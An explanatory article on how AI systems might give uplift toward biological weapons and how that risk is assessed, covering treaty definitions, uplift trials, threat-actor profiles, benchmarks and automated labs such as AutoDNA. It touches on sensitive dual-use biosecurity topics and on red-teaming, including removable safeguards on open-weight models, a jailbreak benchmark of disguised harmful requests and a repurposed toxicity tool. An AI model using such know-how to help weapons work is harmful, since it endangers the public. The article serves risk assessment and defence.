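# AI and biological weapons: which capabilities matter and how the risk is assessed

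## Biological weapons, AI systems and the idea of uplift

A biological weapon uses a living organism, a virus or a toxin (a poison that an organism produces) to kill or sicken people, animals or plants. Several states ran programmes to make such weapons in the twentieth century, and the US State Department (2025) judges in its yearly arms-control report that Russia and North Korea still do. A newer worry is that an AI system could help someone succeed who would otherwise have failed. In 2023 a White House executive order called for tests of whether AI could lower the barriers to making biological and other weapons (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, AI systems matched or beat specialists on many tests of relevant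 knowledge. It was still very uncertain how much that changed the danger in practice. A good part of the argument depends on what counts as a weapon and what counts as help.

### A weapon defined by its purpose

The main treaty on biological weapons is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing, acquiring, transferring, stockpiling and using biological and toxin weapons, and has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

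The treaty defines the agents it covers by their purpose instead of listing forbidden germs, an approach lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. Article I covers any microbe, toxin or other biological agent, however someone obtained or made it, if its type and quantity "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventive, as a vaccine is.) A companion clause covers the means of delivery.

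Suppose two laboratories hold the same microbe. One keeps a small amount to test a new vaccine. The other keeps far more than any vaccine study could use, and its directors plan to use it in an attack. Only the second laboratory breaks the Biological Weapons Convention, even though samples from the two would look the same under a microscope. Because the rule depends on purpose, it doesn't go out of date. If an AI model designs a new toxin next year and somebody makes it for hostile use, the Convention already forbids it. But inspectors, companies and courts have to judge purpose, which is hard to observe.

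This is why so much of the relevant science is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. Vaccine developers need to grow a germ and understand how it causes disease, and a hostile programme would want the same skills. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described scientists who had used Claude for research that could support weapons development, but did not assert that they intended harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told the physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that such research is "multi-use", since the same work can serve civilian medicine, defence or attack. Koblentz added that a military laboratory is not proof of a weapons programme, since the US military also studies diseases that threaten its own troops. To form a view, Koblentz would want to know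 what the researchers had published, who funded them, what their institution was tied to and whether the country showed other signs of a weapons programme.

Governments with intelligence services also struggle to tell permitted research from weapons work. The US State Department says it has difficulty separating some of Iran's permitted work on public health, medicines and biodefence from work that the Convention would prohibit. Sometimes the scientists themselves do not know that they are contributing to a weapons programme. Anthropic cites the Soviet organisation Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers on what was ultimately a weapons effort, though most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. An AI company usually has much less information than a government, often only the text of a request.

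### Four kinds of AI system

The most familiar kind of AI system is the general language model, which learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. Claude and ChatGPT run on these models. A biology student might ask one to explain why two published studies of the same enzyme disagree.

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out several steps, using software or equipment. CRISPR-GPT, for example, uses several agents to plan gene-editing experiments, which make chosen changes to DNA. Chan and colleagues report that junior researchers used CRISPR-GPT to edit genes successfully.

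Biological design tools are trained on biological data, such as protein and gene sequences, to predict or design molecules or genetic sequences. AlphaFold, probably the best known, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Researchers who once needed long laboratory work to find a protein's shape can often start from the prediction.

In an automated laboratory, software directs robots to carry out experiments. BioMARS, for example, combines language models, image-reading models and a two-armed robot to grow cells in culture. Its results were comparable to those of people doing the work by hand.

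In practice, people combine these systems. An agent can run a design tool for a user who could not operate it alone, and can write instructions for a robot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is little research on how much combining systems makes the specialised tools more accessible, especially to novices (people with little or no laboratory experience). The supply of tools is growing. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

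Having many tools does not mean that many are dangerous. Predicting a protein's shape is far from designing a protein that works, which is itself far from producing a living organism. A new genetic sequence may also have no effect, or no harmful one. Chan and colleagues know of no published study that has used AI to design a new human pathogen and then made and tested it in a laboratory, though they think the barriers to turning a design into a physical result are shrinking.

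### Systems built for other purposes

No AI system built for making biological weapons is publicly known. The US State Department mentions AI once in its assessments of individual countries' biological activities, in the assessment of China. It thinks China is "probably" able to use publicly available AI tools in work related to biological weapons, but it names no system built for that purpose.

The lack of a public example is weak evidence that none exists, because a state that had such a system would hide it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that data on how states use AI in this field are often classified. Some models that researchers have built specifically to design toxins fall in a grey area, since doctors use certain toxins as medicines. The Convention's test again depends on what somebody intends to do with the result, whatever the tool is called.

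Published concerns are mainly about AI systems built for purposes other than making weapons, such as public chatbots, research assistants and drug-discovery software. In one early demonstration, scientists took a tool meant to make molecules less toxic and had it propose more toxic ones instead. A government cannot treat a system that millions of people use for homework and medical research like one whose only use is making weapons, which it could ban with little loss to anyone. It has to ask how much the widely used system would add to what a malicious person could already do.

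### Measuring the difference that AI makes

Uplift is how much an AI system improves what a person can do. The cleanest way to measure it is to compare a group that has access to the system with a group that doesn't.

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly divide 200 people with no laboratory training into two groups of 100. Everyone gets the same harmless laboratory task, the same amount of time and access to the internet, and one group also gets an AI system. If 30 people in the internet-only group and 45 in the AI group finish the task, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a success rate 1.5 times as high. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should be similar in talent and patience, so a gap too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the AI system.

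The uplift a study measures depends on what the second group can use. If that group had nothing, not even a search engine, almost any chatbot would appear to provide substantial uplift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes uplift studies as comparisons against a relevant baseline, such as internet access alone. A model may give impressive answers and still provide no uplift if a competent person could find the same information in an afternoon of searching.

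An AI system could add more than a website does. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a web page cannot help somebody who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A good assistant could sort the reliable information from the unreliable and answer follow-up questions. But instructions from AI systems can contain serious errors that a beginner would not notice, as the biodefence scholar Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A person who trusts a wrong answer may end up worse off than one who never asked, so uplift can be zero or negative.

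The same result can also sound very different depending on how researchers report it. If one person in a group of 100 succeeds without AI and two in another group of 100 succeed with it, the success rate doubles. But only one more person has succeeded, and in groups of that size the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers therefore need the success rates as well as the ratio.

The uplift a model provides depends on who uses it and for what task. A student may need a model's explanation to rescue an experiment, while a professor may already know the answer. The same professor may save weeks by giving the model a tedious analysis that the student would never have attempted. Any figure for uplift therefore applies only to particular people using a particular system for a particular task. The term also has more than one meaning. Chan and colleagues define "capability uplift" as the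 ability of AI systems to do complex research faster and with less need for human expertise, which describes the system more than its effect on users. The comparative meaning is narrower and has the advantage of being measurable in an experiment.

### Capability, safeguarded behaviour and risk

The claim that a model "can help make a biological weapon" could be about its capability, its safeguarded behaviour or the risk of harm. Capability is what the system can do without any restraints. Safeguarded behaviour is what it does for a user with refusals, filters and access checks in place. Risk combines how likely somebody is to cause harm in the real world with how bad that harm would be.

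A model might answer nearly every question in a difficult virology exam, while its public version declines the dangerous ones because the developer has added safeguards. The exam result still shows what the model can do, and the refusals show how the public version behaves, but neither gives the odds of an attack. Chan and colleagues stress that those odds also depend on who is using the system, their expertise and intent, and the laboratory tools and materials they can get.

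People confuse these claims in both directions. A model may be able to answer a dangerous question that it refuses, but a user who sees the refusal may conclude that it can't. Safeguards also sometimes fail, and they are weaker still on open-weight models, because anyone can download the model files and remove the safeguards. A developer who wants to measure capability therefore has to test a version without safeguards, since refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do.

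Tests of uplift measure capability, and it is a mistake to treat them as forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trial in which AI systems without the relevant safeguards gave people substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on tasks that stood in for steps towards acquiring a biological weapon. The result is serious evidence about capability, but it is weak evidence of how much help a member of the public would have got from the released product, and weaker still of whether any participant, or anyone like them, would ever want to do harm. Anthropic says its own tests likewise provide evidence of capability but cannot show that anyone would use that capability to develop a weapon.

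Developers often have to act before they can close this gap. In 2025 several of them released models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, although they had not established that the danger was high.

### Tacit knowledge

Much of what separates capability from risk is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A baker can quickly share a recipe, but learning to tell by touch when the dough is ready takes months and is easiest beside someone who already knows. Laboratory work is full of such skills, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that no one person holds them all. Individuals have habits they are unaware of that make an experiment succeed. Teams build up shared know-how that no member fully possesses and that tends to be lost when the team breaks up. An organisation's ways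 of working can help people learn from each other or prevent it. Even a careful written protocol is based on the equipment, water and staff of the laboratory where it was written, so a laboratory elsewhere has to adapt it.

One Soviet production site received detailed written instructions and samples from the institute that had designed a biological weapon, but its staff could not make the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. The whole effort took five years, even though the staff worked for a state with ample money and trained scientists. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concluded from the former American and Soviet programmes that gathering the necessary information and expertise was not enough to guarantee success.

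The history is a limited guide to AI because it comes mostly from large state programmes, and nobody in them had an assistant that could look at a video of an experiment and suggest what had gone wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that even error-free step-by-step advice is still only written knowledge, and the user still has to acquire the skill.

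## Choosing the actors and capabilities to assess

Before testing an AI system, an assessor must decide who might misuse it, what that person would be trying to do, and what the system would add to the means they already have. These decisions determine whom to recruit for a trial, which tasks to set, and what to compare the results with. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommend that a threat scenario cover four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable its product would be as a weapon, what the actor would need, and how much others could limit the harm.

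Assessments differ greatly in the minimum scale of harm they consider. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, sets the lower limit at 100 casualties. The policy institute RAND limited an August 2026 report to events roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). An AI system could make a considerable difference to an attack near the 100-casualty limit but hardly any to one on the scale RAND considered.

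Assessors need a baseline to measure what a system adds, and developers disagree about which one to use. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, explains that some compare a model with the online resources of a fixed past year, and others with whatever the public can use today. If each new model is compared with the public tools of its own day, including last year's chatbots, every release may appear to add little even when the total change over five years is large. A fixed-year baseline avoids this problem but becomes less realistic as time passes.

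### Novices, scientists and states

Most assessments start with a novice who wants to make a known weapon. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring uplift for actors with little skill. But assessors define these actors differently. Participants in the biological part of the Amazon study needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics, and could not have completed a biology degree. Anthropic's policy describes people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A biology graduate, or a physics graduate who never studied biology, would fit Anthropic's description but could not have joined Amazon's study. The difference could affect the results. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices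 do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

A trial suits this scenario well because researchers can recruit ordinary people, give them harmless tasks modelled on known procedures, and compare the results with the expected ones.

Assessing whether a model could help trained scientists create something new requires different tests, because there is no answer key for a discovery no one has made. The Frontier Model Forum suggests examining whether a model can produce hypotheses that experts find highly plausible, or predict the results of unpublished experiments. Developers also use red-teaming, in which specialists act as attackers and probe the model for dangerous help. Tests for this group should measure speed as well as completion. A skilled team might complete a project with or without AI, so a test that records only whether it finished would show no uplift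 even if AI had cut the work from twelve months to six.

A state programme is even harder to study, because researchers cannot recruit one for a trial. Assessors must rely on expert judgement and on difficult research tasks that stand in for the real work. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less from AI in relative terms, because they already have so much capability. But a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms once a state combines it with specialist staff, private data and advanced equipment. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that even extensive testing could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately resourced state programme. This reflects the limits of the tests and is not evidence that the model would help.

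Many possible actors fall between these types. RAND's August report used six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose AI and biological research come close to America's. Chan and colleagues point out that an organised group can pool its members' skills, and that insiders, who already have authorised access, can get around checks on identity and permission. The choice of actor also affects what a government does with the findings. According to ScholarPeer, RAND's analysts think that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that a state mostly has to be deterred.

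Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing every actor by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, facilities, money and time. Any of them can change a test result. For example, if a model gets a task right on 3% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an actor with the time and money for five attempts has about a 14% chance of getting at least one right answer (1 − 0.97⁵). An actor with enough for 100 attempts has about a 95% chance, but also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which may take expertise that a novice lacks.

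Few developers are this specific. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve of them and found that some, including those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, do not describe an actor. Others use labels such as "low skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Most developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, have published no description of the actors that concern them, although they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

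### Matching capabilities to tests

Assessors often divide weapon development into broad stages, from the first idea to eventual use, and ask what an AI system could contribute to each. To build a test, they need something narrower, a capability they can observe. Chan and colleagues recommend separately measuring the ability to find information, plan experiments, troubleshoot, carry out physical work and recover from failure. They also discuss biological design and software use. The Frontier Model Forum's separate guide to biological tests includes a category for systems that carry out steps themselves, either on a computer or in the physical world. A machine doing physical work needs perception and the ability to handle objects, plus navigation if it moves around.

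The same guide describes three main methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that lets assessors compare models. In a red-team exercise, experts can adapt their approach as they go, so they can uncover problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. A controlled trial of uplift measures what a person can do with the system, while the other two methods usually measure the system itself.

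The table below lists several public benchmarks. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on research skills such as interpreting figures and working with DNA sequences. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers hazardous knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. BioRiskEval is designed for models trained on biological data, and ABC-Bench contains tasks for AI agents.

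| Capability | Kind of test that measures it | Public biosecurity test? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and combining information | Benchmark questions; trials against people with internet access only | Yes: LAB-Bench, WMDP |
| Planning | Experts score written plans without knowing who had AI help | In part: single studies, such as that of Gupta and colleagues, but no shared test |
| Troubleshooting | Questions about experiments that went wrong; trials with people | Yes: Virology Capabilities Test |
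| Biological design | Benchmarks for design tools, followed by harmless laboratory checks | Yes, for the computer stage: BioRiskEval |
| Use of software | Tasks that an AI agent completes with real programs | Yes: ABC-Bench |
| Perception | Questions about images; observation of laboratory work | In part: figures and images in written benchmarks |
| Handling of objects | A robot performs a harmless procedure, and assessors compare its results with a person's | **None** |
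| Navigation | A machine finds its way through an unfamiliar space | **None** |

"None" here means that neither the Frontier Model Forum nor Chan and colleagues list a public biosecurity test of that capability. Robotics researchers do test handling and navigation, but for other purposes. ABC-Bench comes close to testing handling, since it has agents write instructions for a laboratory robot. A demonstration such as BioMARS, the cell-culture robot, shows that one system managed one job, but it doesn't let assessors compare systems or follow progress from year to year.

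Assessments cover work on a computer better than physical work, where much of the difficulty of making a weapon lies. This is partly because a benchmark can run automatically in an afternoon, while a physical test needs equipment, materials and supervision.

Testing each capability alone can also miss what a combination can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, from July 2026, warns that agents may make design tools usable by novices and may also extend what experts can achieve. An assessor who examines the agent and the tool separately may see neither effect. An agent with little knowledge of protein design might still be very good at choosing a program that designs proteins, running it and explaining its output. The Forum therefore wants developers to test agents and tools together.

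### What three reviews concluded

People disagree about AI and biological weapons partly because they assess different kinds of system. The National Academies' early 2025 assessment focused on biological design tools. It found that these tools could already design toxins, though the resulting threat would probably stay local. The tools might also model a few features of existing pathogens related to the severity of disease, but scarce data and the complexity of biology limited them. No tool could design a virus from scratch. Physical production remained a bottleneck, and the tools did not necessarily make it easier.

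The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy in which officials start testing models for a dangerous property if researchers assemble data from which a model could learn it. A model can only learn patterns that its training data contain, so new datasets can give early warning of new abilities. AlphaFold, for instance, depended on a public collection of about 200,000 protein structures determined by experiment.

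The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives more attention to general language models and concludes that they can bring together relevant information and tailor it to a user faster than an internet search. It describes the evidence on whether this produces uplift in practice as mixed. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they were small, may have recruited unrepresentative people and quickly became outdated. The newer trial already described found that the models helped substantially. The report also raises concerns about access to design tools, as well as what the tools can do. It cites an index that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Chan and colleagues report that the index examined 57 such tools in detail, so the percentages represent about 13 tools, eight of them fully open source.

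In a September 2026 review of both kinds of system, Chan and colleagues conclude that AI provides uplift mainly on digital tasks. Tacit knowledge and physical work are still substantial barriers in the laboratory, but the researchers do not expect these barriers to last indefinitely, because automated laboratories could take over some of the physical work.

The reviews conflict most clearly on whether AI tools can design viruses, mostly because they were written at different times. The National Academies wrote that no tool could do this, but researchers later used a biological model to generate complete viral genomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the first genome-scale generative design and stresses that the virus infects bacteria, not people. According to Chan and colleagues, 16 of the designs worked. However, the researchers started from a known virus, and a later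 analysis of designs from such models found that the working ones were close to known relatives. The National Academies' statement is therefore out of date as a general claim about viruses, though nobody has published the same result for a human pathogen.

The reviews also differ on who benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or enables novices. According to Chan and colleagues, specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts from neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. At a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), several participants linked language models with wider access, and others linked design tools with making experts more capable. That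 division was reasonable when only specialists could run the design tools, but it becomes less useful as AI agents learn to run them for non-specialists.

These differences affect policy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) contrasts the National Academies' report with one from RAND, which tested advanced language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. The National Academies' report could support continued monitoring, while RAND's could support earlier preventive action. A government that read only one of them might mistake findings about one kind of system for a conclusion about AI in general.

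### When the scenario does not fit the conclusion

Findings about novices may not apply to experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to language models for work in a physical laboratory. The models did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the tasks. This result alone can't show that AI adds little to the biological threat, because the participants were not experts. A novice may fail because of poor bench technique, however good the advice is. An expert already has the technique and may instead need help analysing data or choosing between designs, and a trial of novices isn't set up to detect whether models provide that help.

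A positive result can also be mistaken for evidence that AI turns novices into experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the novices with AI beat the experts. But the experts had only the internet, so the comparison does not show how well they would have done with the same AI. The study also did not test anyone's ability to do the physical work.

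Experts who learn nothing new from a model may make the opposite error and report that it offers no uplift. Chan and colleagues therefore want assessors to report uplift separately for each group of users instead of applying one group's result to everyone.

Developers agree most about the novice, but the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the people in the cases Anthropic reported in September 2026 were "working scientists". An assessment limited to novices would therefore leave out people who already use these systems for sensitive work. The cases cannot show which group is more dangerous, partly because there are only a handful of them and partly because a scientist's detailed requests may be easier to notice than a beginner's vague ones.

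Scenarios also go out of date. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one participant at the 2025 meeting said that research then shaping policy was published in 2024 and used AI models from 2022. Findings about those models could be correct but of little use in judging what an actor could do with a current one.

Zhang recommends that assessors write down their assumptions about the actor before testing begins, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise they could choose whichever measure supports the conclusion they prefer. The Amazon study shows that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Gupta and colleagues tested plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and by one measure the model's instructions reached expert level across these fields. But the researchers had defined material uplift as an improvement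 over what people could do with public tools, and they confirmed such uplift only for radiological weapons.

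## Assessing perception, planning and navigation in laboratories and machines

Gupta and colleagues tested plans, which still have to be carried out. In biology, people with hands-on training have mostly done that work. Machines now do some of it, so an assessor also needs to know how well they perceive, plan, handle objects and move around.

Perception means interpreting images and instrument readings, such as noticing that a tube is empty. Planning means putting steps in order and revising them when one fails. Manipulation means handling objects, such as uncapping a tube without spilling its contents. Navigation means moving through a space, such as carrying a tube to a room down the corridor. People in laboratory trials can show a model a photograph and then decide for themselves what to do, but a machine working alone has to act on what it perceives.

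Assessors need to test perception, planning and navigation separately because a bad result doesn't show which one failed. If an instrument detects no DNA in a sample, the sample may have contained none, the robot may have missed the tube, or the software may have misread the result. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) describes a "persistent reality gap" in biological experiments. Its examples include contamination, sample mix-ups, ambiguous instructions and faults that set off no alarm.

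Planning an experiment for a robot also involves the tedious work of translating a researcher's goals into exact commands. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), from a US government laboratory, calls setting up such experiments "surprisingly slow". The laboratory built an AI agent system, AutoLabs, to do this translation. Chan and colleagues report that BioMARS, the cell-culture robot, does more of the job, writing the procedure, converting it into commands and detecting errors in carrying it out.

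### General progress in robotics

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, the company's most capable vision-language-action model according to *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). Such a model uses camera images and instructions in words to control a robot's movements. DeepMind tried it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting (moving small measured amounts of liquid). Its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the previous model's, depending on the type of task.

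Success rates still varied widely between tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The earlier model's rates were 0%, 29% and 0%.

DeepMind also tested a humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the line needed, with 96% success. DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they lasted, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The number of trials matters because a robot that succeeds in 24 of 25 attempts also scores 96%, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%.

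These figures are evidence that machines in general are getting better at handling objects, and that the success rate on one task is a poor predictor of the success rate on another. None of them measures biological ability, even though pipetting was among the tasks.

### How small failure rates add up

If its failures were independent of one another, a robot that had to close the toolbox, fetch the mug and then sweep the floor would complete all three tasks only about 36% of the time (0.93 × 0.75 × 0.52). A far more reliable machine, with a 95% chance of success at each step, would also complete a 20-step job only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete that job 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at about 99.7% of its steps, or fail roughly once in 390 steps.

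This calculation assumes that a single failure ruins the job. Suppose instead that the machine notices every failure and retries the step once. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95), and the whole job succeeds about 95% of the time. The improvement comes entirely from perception and planning, since each attempt still has a 95% chance of success.

Real failures are often not independent. If a badly aligned arm caused the first failure, it will probably cause a second, and trying again will help less than calculated. But failures with a shared cause also tend to occur in the same runs, so more of the other runs may finish without a failure. An assessor can only find out which pattern applies by recording the failures at each step.

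How much work a failure ruins also depends on how the experiments are organised. In one project, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that was trying to produce a protein more cheaply. The system ran more than 36,000 tests in two months and cut the cost by about 40% compared with an earlier published result, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Each test tried a different mixture, so a spoiled test lost the researchers one data point, whereas one spoiled step in a 20-step procedure can ruin the whole procedure. Completing many separate experiments is therefore weak evidence that a machine could complete one long procedure.

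### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, completed a very long procedure. *Nature* published the work in November 2026. A user describes an experiment in ordinary language, AI agents plan it, and robotic arms carry samples between more than 20 types of instruments.

Earlier automated laboratories mostly followed procedures that experts had set up for a particular experiment, with AI helping at some stages. AutoDNA's builders designed the whole laboratory around AI. According to VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to run a team of agents. Different agents search the literature, design the procedure, manage chemicals and control the equipment. A central agent assigns tasks and decides what to do next based on the results.

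The builders also gave each instrument a plain-language description of what it can do and a standard software interface, so that a language model could use the lab's different machines, according to 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*. A separate scheduling system checks the programs that the agents write, tracks the state of each instrument and decides when each job runs.

In the longest demonstration, the researchers asked AutoDNA to store a sentence attributed to Stephen Hawking in DNA and then read it back, which it did without error. The work took 11,382 hardware operations over about eight days, or roughly one a minute. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work* (2026) summarises three other demonstrations. AutoDNA made DNA with yields comparable to experts', found a cancer mutation that clinical testing had also found, and ran several procedures at once, which sped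 up the work 3.2 times.

The storage result is impressive because of the number of operations involved. If each operation had been 99.9% reliable and any failure had ended the run, the chance of finishing would have been about 1 in 88,000. Either the machines were much more reliable than that, or many of the failures were harmless or were corrected, by people or automatically.

### What people still did

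Published accounts differ on how much people helped. EconoTimes reports that they only maintained the equipment, for example by restocking it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, lists considerably more human help and is the better source, because it draws partly on the methods section of the *Nature* paper. The accounts may differ partly because they cover different periods. People mostly replaced supplies during the eight days of the storage experiment, but they had done a great deal of work before it began.

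Sorted roughly by the skill it takes, the human work looks like this:

| Kind of help | What people did for AutoDNA | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Built and configured the laboratory | High, but mostly at the start |
| Preparing supplies | Made up the chemicals that the experiments used | Moderate |
| Restocking | Replaced solutions and tubes, and added 108 pipette tips | Low |
| Repair | Helped with a few equipment failures | Depends on the fault |
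| Interpretation | Made sense of some of the results | High |

AutoDNA therefore does not show that a novice could do dangerous biological work. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells or animals. Specialists built the laboratory and were on hand when it broke down. As Turner points out, the paper also does not measure how much help a novice would get.

The result still matters for the argument about tacit knowledge. The designers of the Soviet production site had to bring their skill in person, whereas AutoDNA's builders put part of theirs into machines and software that others can later use without learning it. Turner expects automated laboratories to lower the expertise that users need for both useful research and risky work. If such a laboratory took orders from outsiders, the risk would depend largely on whom it served and which experiments it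 agreed to run, which are matters for the rules on remote laboratories. The same equipment would probably do better with Google's current models, which are well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Operational safety and biosecurity

AutoDNA tests code in a simulation before running it on its instruments. The simulation might catch an instruction to take a measurement before the sample is in the machine. In the GPT-5 protein project, software similarly checked that each proposed experiment was scientifically sound and that the laboratory's equipment could perform it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*.

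Neither check assesses whether the experiment should be run at all. Turner quotes James Zou, who wrote a commentary published alongside the AutoDNA paper, as saying that "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Operational safety means carrying out the work correctly, while biosecurity means preventing misuse. A harmful experiment can pass every operational check if its instructions contain no mistakes, and a typing error can make a harmless one fail. Better operational safety could even make misuse easier, since the checks would also correct a malicious user's mistakes. Zou therefore wants laboratories to screen experiments before running them.

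Accidents are another problem. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, uses "biosafety" to mean managing accidents and errors, which are more frequent than misuse but usually do less damage. It argues that AI will bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but lack safety staff. Screening only for bad intentions would let them through, so a laboratory also has to assess whether it can do the proposed work safely.

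Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, worried that nobody could keep track of a system like AutoDNA once it was running. Turner quotes him as saying, "It's really important to have the human in the loop." Haibo Chen, a co-author of the AutoDNA paper, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with steps that a person must authorise and a way to monitor and pause experiments. Nobody could usefully review an operation every minute for eight days, but a person could approve the whole proposal at the start, and again at a few points where the plan changes or the work becomes more sensitive.

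Robotics companies have started to test for misuse of machines. DeepMind published ASIMOV-Jailbreak with Gemini Robotics 2.5. The benchmark contains several hundred harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones, covering dozens of kinds of situation. 凤凰网科技 reports that a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. A good score would show that a model is hard to trick in general, but a laboratory would still need its own biological test.

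### How to test an automated laboratory

Turner argues that biosecurity tests should measure what users can do with the complete system, including the software, the robots and the screening. Assessors can do this with harmless stand-in tasks, such as storing a sentence in DNA, where anyone can check whether the same sentence comes back. The task should be about as long as the work the assessor is worried about, since a machine that does well over five steps may do badly over fifty. It should also demand similar kinds of handling and judgement. AutoDNA's success with DNA, for example, would be a poor predictor of its success with living cells.

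Somebody outside the project should confirm the results by another method, as clinical testing did for the cancer mutation. Automated laboratories work fast, but their results can still be wrong. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the researchers behind one such laboratory corrected a paper they published in 2023.

To test perception and recovery, assessors can plant faults, such as an empty tube or a mislabelled sample, and count how many the system detects and how many it corrects. They can also count how often it carries on and confidently reports a wrong result, which would be the most misleading outcome for a user who lacks the training to doubt it.

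Assessors should log every human intervention, with its time, its reason and the skill it took. Suppose that two laboratories each complete 18 of 20 runs, but people only restock supplies in the first, while an engineer steps in 40 times in the second. The second laboratory might have finished hardly any runs without the engineer. A fair report would therefore also give the share of runs that finished with no help beyond restocking. The log should include remote help, because an engineer who fixes a robot from home has still supplied expertise.

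The choice of users matters as much as the choice of task. If novices and specialists get equally good results from the same laboratory, the system is probably supplying most of the expertise. If the specialists do much better, their own knowledge still matters, perhaps because they ask for more sensible experiments or spot a suspicious result. Adding groups that do the task without the system would let the test measure uplift, but the extra runs would be expensive because each could take days and occupy the whole laboratory.

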